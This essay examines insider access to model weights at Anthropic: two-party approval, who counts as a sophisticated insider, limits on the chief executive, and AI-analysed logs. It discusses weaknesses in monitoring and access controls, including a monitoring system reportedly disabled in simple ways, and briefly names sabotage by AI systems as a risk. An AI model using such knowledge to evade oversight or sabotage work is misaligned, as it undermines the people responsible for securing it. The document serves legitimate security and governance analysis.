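In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". The plan included tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights, and fake weights to lure intruders. It was still on the company's policy page in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls on access to model weights that the company had in place by the time it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. Anthropic says these controls are meant to make the weights less likely to be exposed if someone takes over a single account.

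The control was one of more than 100 that Anthropic added for AI Safety Level 3, its set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. The security safeguards should protect the model's weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders". They don't cover "sophisticated insiders", insiders working for a state, or state hackers who target Anthropic specifically.

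### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. A newly hired researcher who can request access is therefore sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the finance department is basic.

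Anyone who uses two-party control to get to the weights is requesting access, which makes them a sophisticated insider. Anthropic's standard therefore doesn't require the control to stop them. The control still helps, because a dishonest researcher has to deceive or recruit a colleague, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will be enough.

Super-administrators also fall outside the standard, because they can request access or give themselves the right to request it. The definition is less clear about someone who would need a few steps to get that access. At the example company, an identity administrator has no role in the cloud. Judged by her current permissions, she is a basic insider, and the standard would require robust controls against her. If the definition also counts permissions she could gain, she is a sophisticated insider and out of scope. The second reading describes her power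 better, but it also puts more people outside the standard, including help desk staff who can reset a research engineer's authenticator.

Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated these safeguards. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives three reasons:

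- The weapons scenarios involve many people using an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft.
- Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they don't significantly affect the risk.
- For models that automate AI research, the main concern was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't depend on theft.

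The first reason is plausible, although a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. The second is weaker, because a small group can still pose a substantial risk. Suppose 100 employees could steal the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

None of the three reasons covers a senior insider who misuses a model without removing it from the company, one of Forethought's main concerns.

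### What Anthropic said in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic stated in the report that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet withstand both such insiders and the most capable state hackers.

The report lists ten security controls for the weights, two of which most directly concern powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic requires privileged cloud identities to reauthenticate every hour, and its network policies block privileged operations from unapproved locations. Both controls would hinder a thief who had stolen an administrator's session, but not an administrator working from an approved location, who could sign in again each hour.

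Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six. If every combination of six were equally likely, there would be an 87 percent chance that the caveats affected two-party approval, hourly authentication or both. The public can't tell whether the caveats are minor.

Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive the full report rather than the redacted one. This lets more people inside the company challenge a misleading claim, as intended, but a dishonest recipient would also know about weaknesses that outside researchers can't examine.

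### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Readers of Anthropic's policy have disagreed about whether "insiders" includes employees of the companies that run Anthropic's machines. An engineer at a cloud provider might be able to access a server that holds the model weights without ever having worked for Anthropic.

"Insiders" could mean only Anthropic's own employees. The security standard lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers, and attaches its footnote defining basic and sophisticated insiders to those words. Anthropic also treats attacks on cloud providers separately, as supply chain attacks. On this reading, the exclusion for sophisticated insiders doesn't apply to the provider's engineer. If she and her colleagues stole the weights for their employer, they would be a corporate espionage team, which the standard says Anthropic must be highly protected against.

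The other reading follows the definitions, which refer to "an insider" with access to certain systems and don't specify an employer. The provider's engineer may have that access. If she does, she would be a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic's standard wouldn't require protection against her.

The wording supports the first reading better, but that reading sets a standard that is hard to meet because the provider owns the machines. Systems like AWS's Nitro meet part of that standard by giving the provider's staff no way to log in. Anthropic also requires outside partners to have equivalent security, including protections against their own insiders and approval for access to deployed models. This reduces the risk under either reading, but Anthropic depends on the partners to enforce the rules.

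People who aren't on a developer's payroll can gain unauthorized access to its models. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors didn't get any model weights. OpenAI's framework explicitly counts contractors as personnel but doesn't mention the staff of cloud providers.

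On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and for platform security, because it is building more data centers of its own. Technicians at those data centers may work directly for Anthropic, which would make them insiders under both readings.

### A recommendation that includes the chief executive

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. For each capability threshold, a table lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and the two can differ.

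The strictest recommendations apply at the threshold for automated research and development. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if AI is plausibly the main reason that overall AI progress has doubled in speed and seems likely to accelerate further.

At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use its AI to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need rules for internal use of its models, with controls or monitoring to stop people from getting around them. These would apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", and to the most privileged technical employees, so they would cover both a super-administrator and the executive who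 can give her orders.

At this threshold, Anthropic also recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. The scale ranks the security of weights by the attackers it should withstand, and insiders already appear at the third level, alongside cybercrime groups. A developer that excludes people with access to the weights from the attackers it defends against therefore falls short of SL4. SL4 doesn't specify how many super-administrators a company may have, so two companies could both reach it with different minimum coalitions.

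Anthropic hasn't committed to following this recommendation. It writes that it can't follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because careful developers could fall behind less careful ones. Its own plans for the same threshold include ambitious security research, central logs, tests of its models and outside review of its Risk Reports, but no technical limits on the chief executive.

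An appendix makes the recommendation partly binding. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument of the kind described in the industry-wide column. It will delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors near the threshold can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk.

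Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions apply, and expects that it often won't have enough information to be sure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so the chief executive would help decide whether the safeguards against the chief executive are good enough.

Other people have some influence over that decision. The board must approve changes to the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve a Risk Report if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The Trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Employees can report violations anonymously, and a board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. The policy has no equivalent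 rule for reports about the chief executive.

### Central records analyzed by AI

One of Anthropic's plans could affect super-administrators sooner. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it has central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders.

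Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate research as soon as early 2027, months before the target date of July 1, 2027 for a broad set of security improvements to protect weights and training.

Someone still has to check what the AI flags. Suppose the records contain a million actions a day and the AI wrongly flags one in 10,000. That would produce 700 false alarms a week, while Anthropic's researchers now review about 50 cases a week by hand. The company could start with its most powerful accounts. If 30 administrators each take 200 privileged actions a day, the same error rate gives about four false alarms a week, and the reviewers could check them all.

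The monitoring also has to keep working when an administrator wants to turn it off. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its system for monitoring internal AI use could be disabled in simple ways, which it described only in the unredacted report. A METR employee tested the system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The published goal doesn't specify who could turn off the new record-keeping or who would receive an alert about an executive.

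### The case for technical limits on leaders

Leaders can override a rule that depends on staff to enforce it, as they allegedly did at the Labor Relations Board. Automation could make this worse. A harmful project that now needs 50 engineers gives 50 people the chance to refuse or report it. If AI systems could do the same work, the chief executive might need the help of only one administrator. The automated research threshold is therefore a sensible point at which to require limits on leaders, but those limits take time to build, so a company would have to start well before reaching the threshold.

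Limits that outsiders can check would also make a developer's promises more credible. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies. He wrote that without them the public can hardly trust what the companies say about safety. He also wants auditors to use simulated attacks to test how well developers protect their model weights.

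### The case against them

Waiting for approvals in an emergency can be harmful. Suppose an intruder is copying a 2-terabyte model at 1 gigabyte per second, which takes about 33 minutes. If only the chief executive and two approvers acting together can cut off the connection, and it takes 40 minutes to reach them all, the intruder will have copied the whole model.

A company can avoid most of this problem by making access harder to grant than to remove. Any one of several people could block a connection or suspend an account, but restoring access would take more than one person. Someone could still misuse the power to block, for example by suspending the security team before stealing the weights, so this emergency power should not extend to the logs, the alarms or the people who can reverse the decision.

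Some emergencies require broad access. If the identity provider fails, someone may need to rebuild roles and sign-in rules quickly, and no short list of permitted actions will cover everything they need to do. An emergency account that two people must open together is slower to use than a single administrator's account, but much faster than waiting for a board meeting. OpenAI's acceptance of exceptions in 2024 reflects a similar need for flexibility in everyday research.

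The other objection is that if three engineers could refuse a chief executive's instructions indefinitely, they would have power over the company without being accountable for its conduct. The chief executive answers to the board, regulators and courts for what the company does. If a court orders the company to preserve records or stop using a model, she has to make sure it happens. She may also need to investigate an administrator she suspects of theft.

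A board can set technical limits without giving engineers that kind of veto. It can require two people to approve access to the weights, just as a company may require two signatures on a large check. The chief executive could still order an investigation, close a product or dismiss an approver, but she couldn't read the weights alone or without leaving a record.

The power to dismiss approvers could still undermine the arrangement. If someone can replace two of the three approvers in an afternoon with people who will obey her, the approval requirement delays her only that long. The board could require its own consent for a replacement, or a one-week waiting period with notice to an outside auditor. These rules would also slow an honest reorganization, and they wouldn't protect against a board that agrees with her.

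The case for limits is strongest for a few actions that are rarely urgent: copying the weights, changing them outside the normal process, giving someone an unmonitored model, and weakening the logs. It is much weaker for ordinary repairs, where delays are frequent and a mistake is usually reversible.

### Information that outsiders still lack

Neither OpenAI's two documents nor Anthropic's policy, roadmap and 2025 account of its safeguards give enough information to calculate a minimum coalition.

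| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does access to weights need approval? | Yes, from an unstated number of people | Yes, from a second person |
| Does the access expire? | Yes, as of 2024 | Yes |
| Which insiders are outside the security standard? | Not stated | Those who have or can request access to systems that process weights |
| Are there technical limits on the chief executive? | Not stated | Recommended for the industry, not promised |
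| How many people hold root or an equivalent role? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who can change the approval system or reset an approver's credentials? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who can open the emergency accounts? | Not stated | Not stated |

The companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. Attackers could use administrators' names to choose whom to bribe or threaten, and details of alarms to avoid setting them off. Knowing the number of administrators would help them much less. An attacker who learns that a company has four Global Administrators still doesn't know who they are, and would have guessed that there were only a few.

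Embedded evaluators could check the answers without publishing them. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support such work. The evaluators wouldn't need access to the weights, and having it would make them sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's definition. They could do much of the work with permission to read role assignments, group memberships, approval rules and recovery settings. They would also have to interview the people who control phone numbers, domain names and safes.

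An evaluator could then publish the minimum number of people needed for each sensitive action, such as two for reading the weights, along with the date of the check and any systems it left out. A minimum of one would embarrass the company, and publishing it before the company had fixed the problem could help an attacker. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance on a deadline for repairs, after which the evaluator would publish the number whether or not it had improved.
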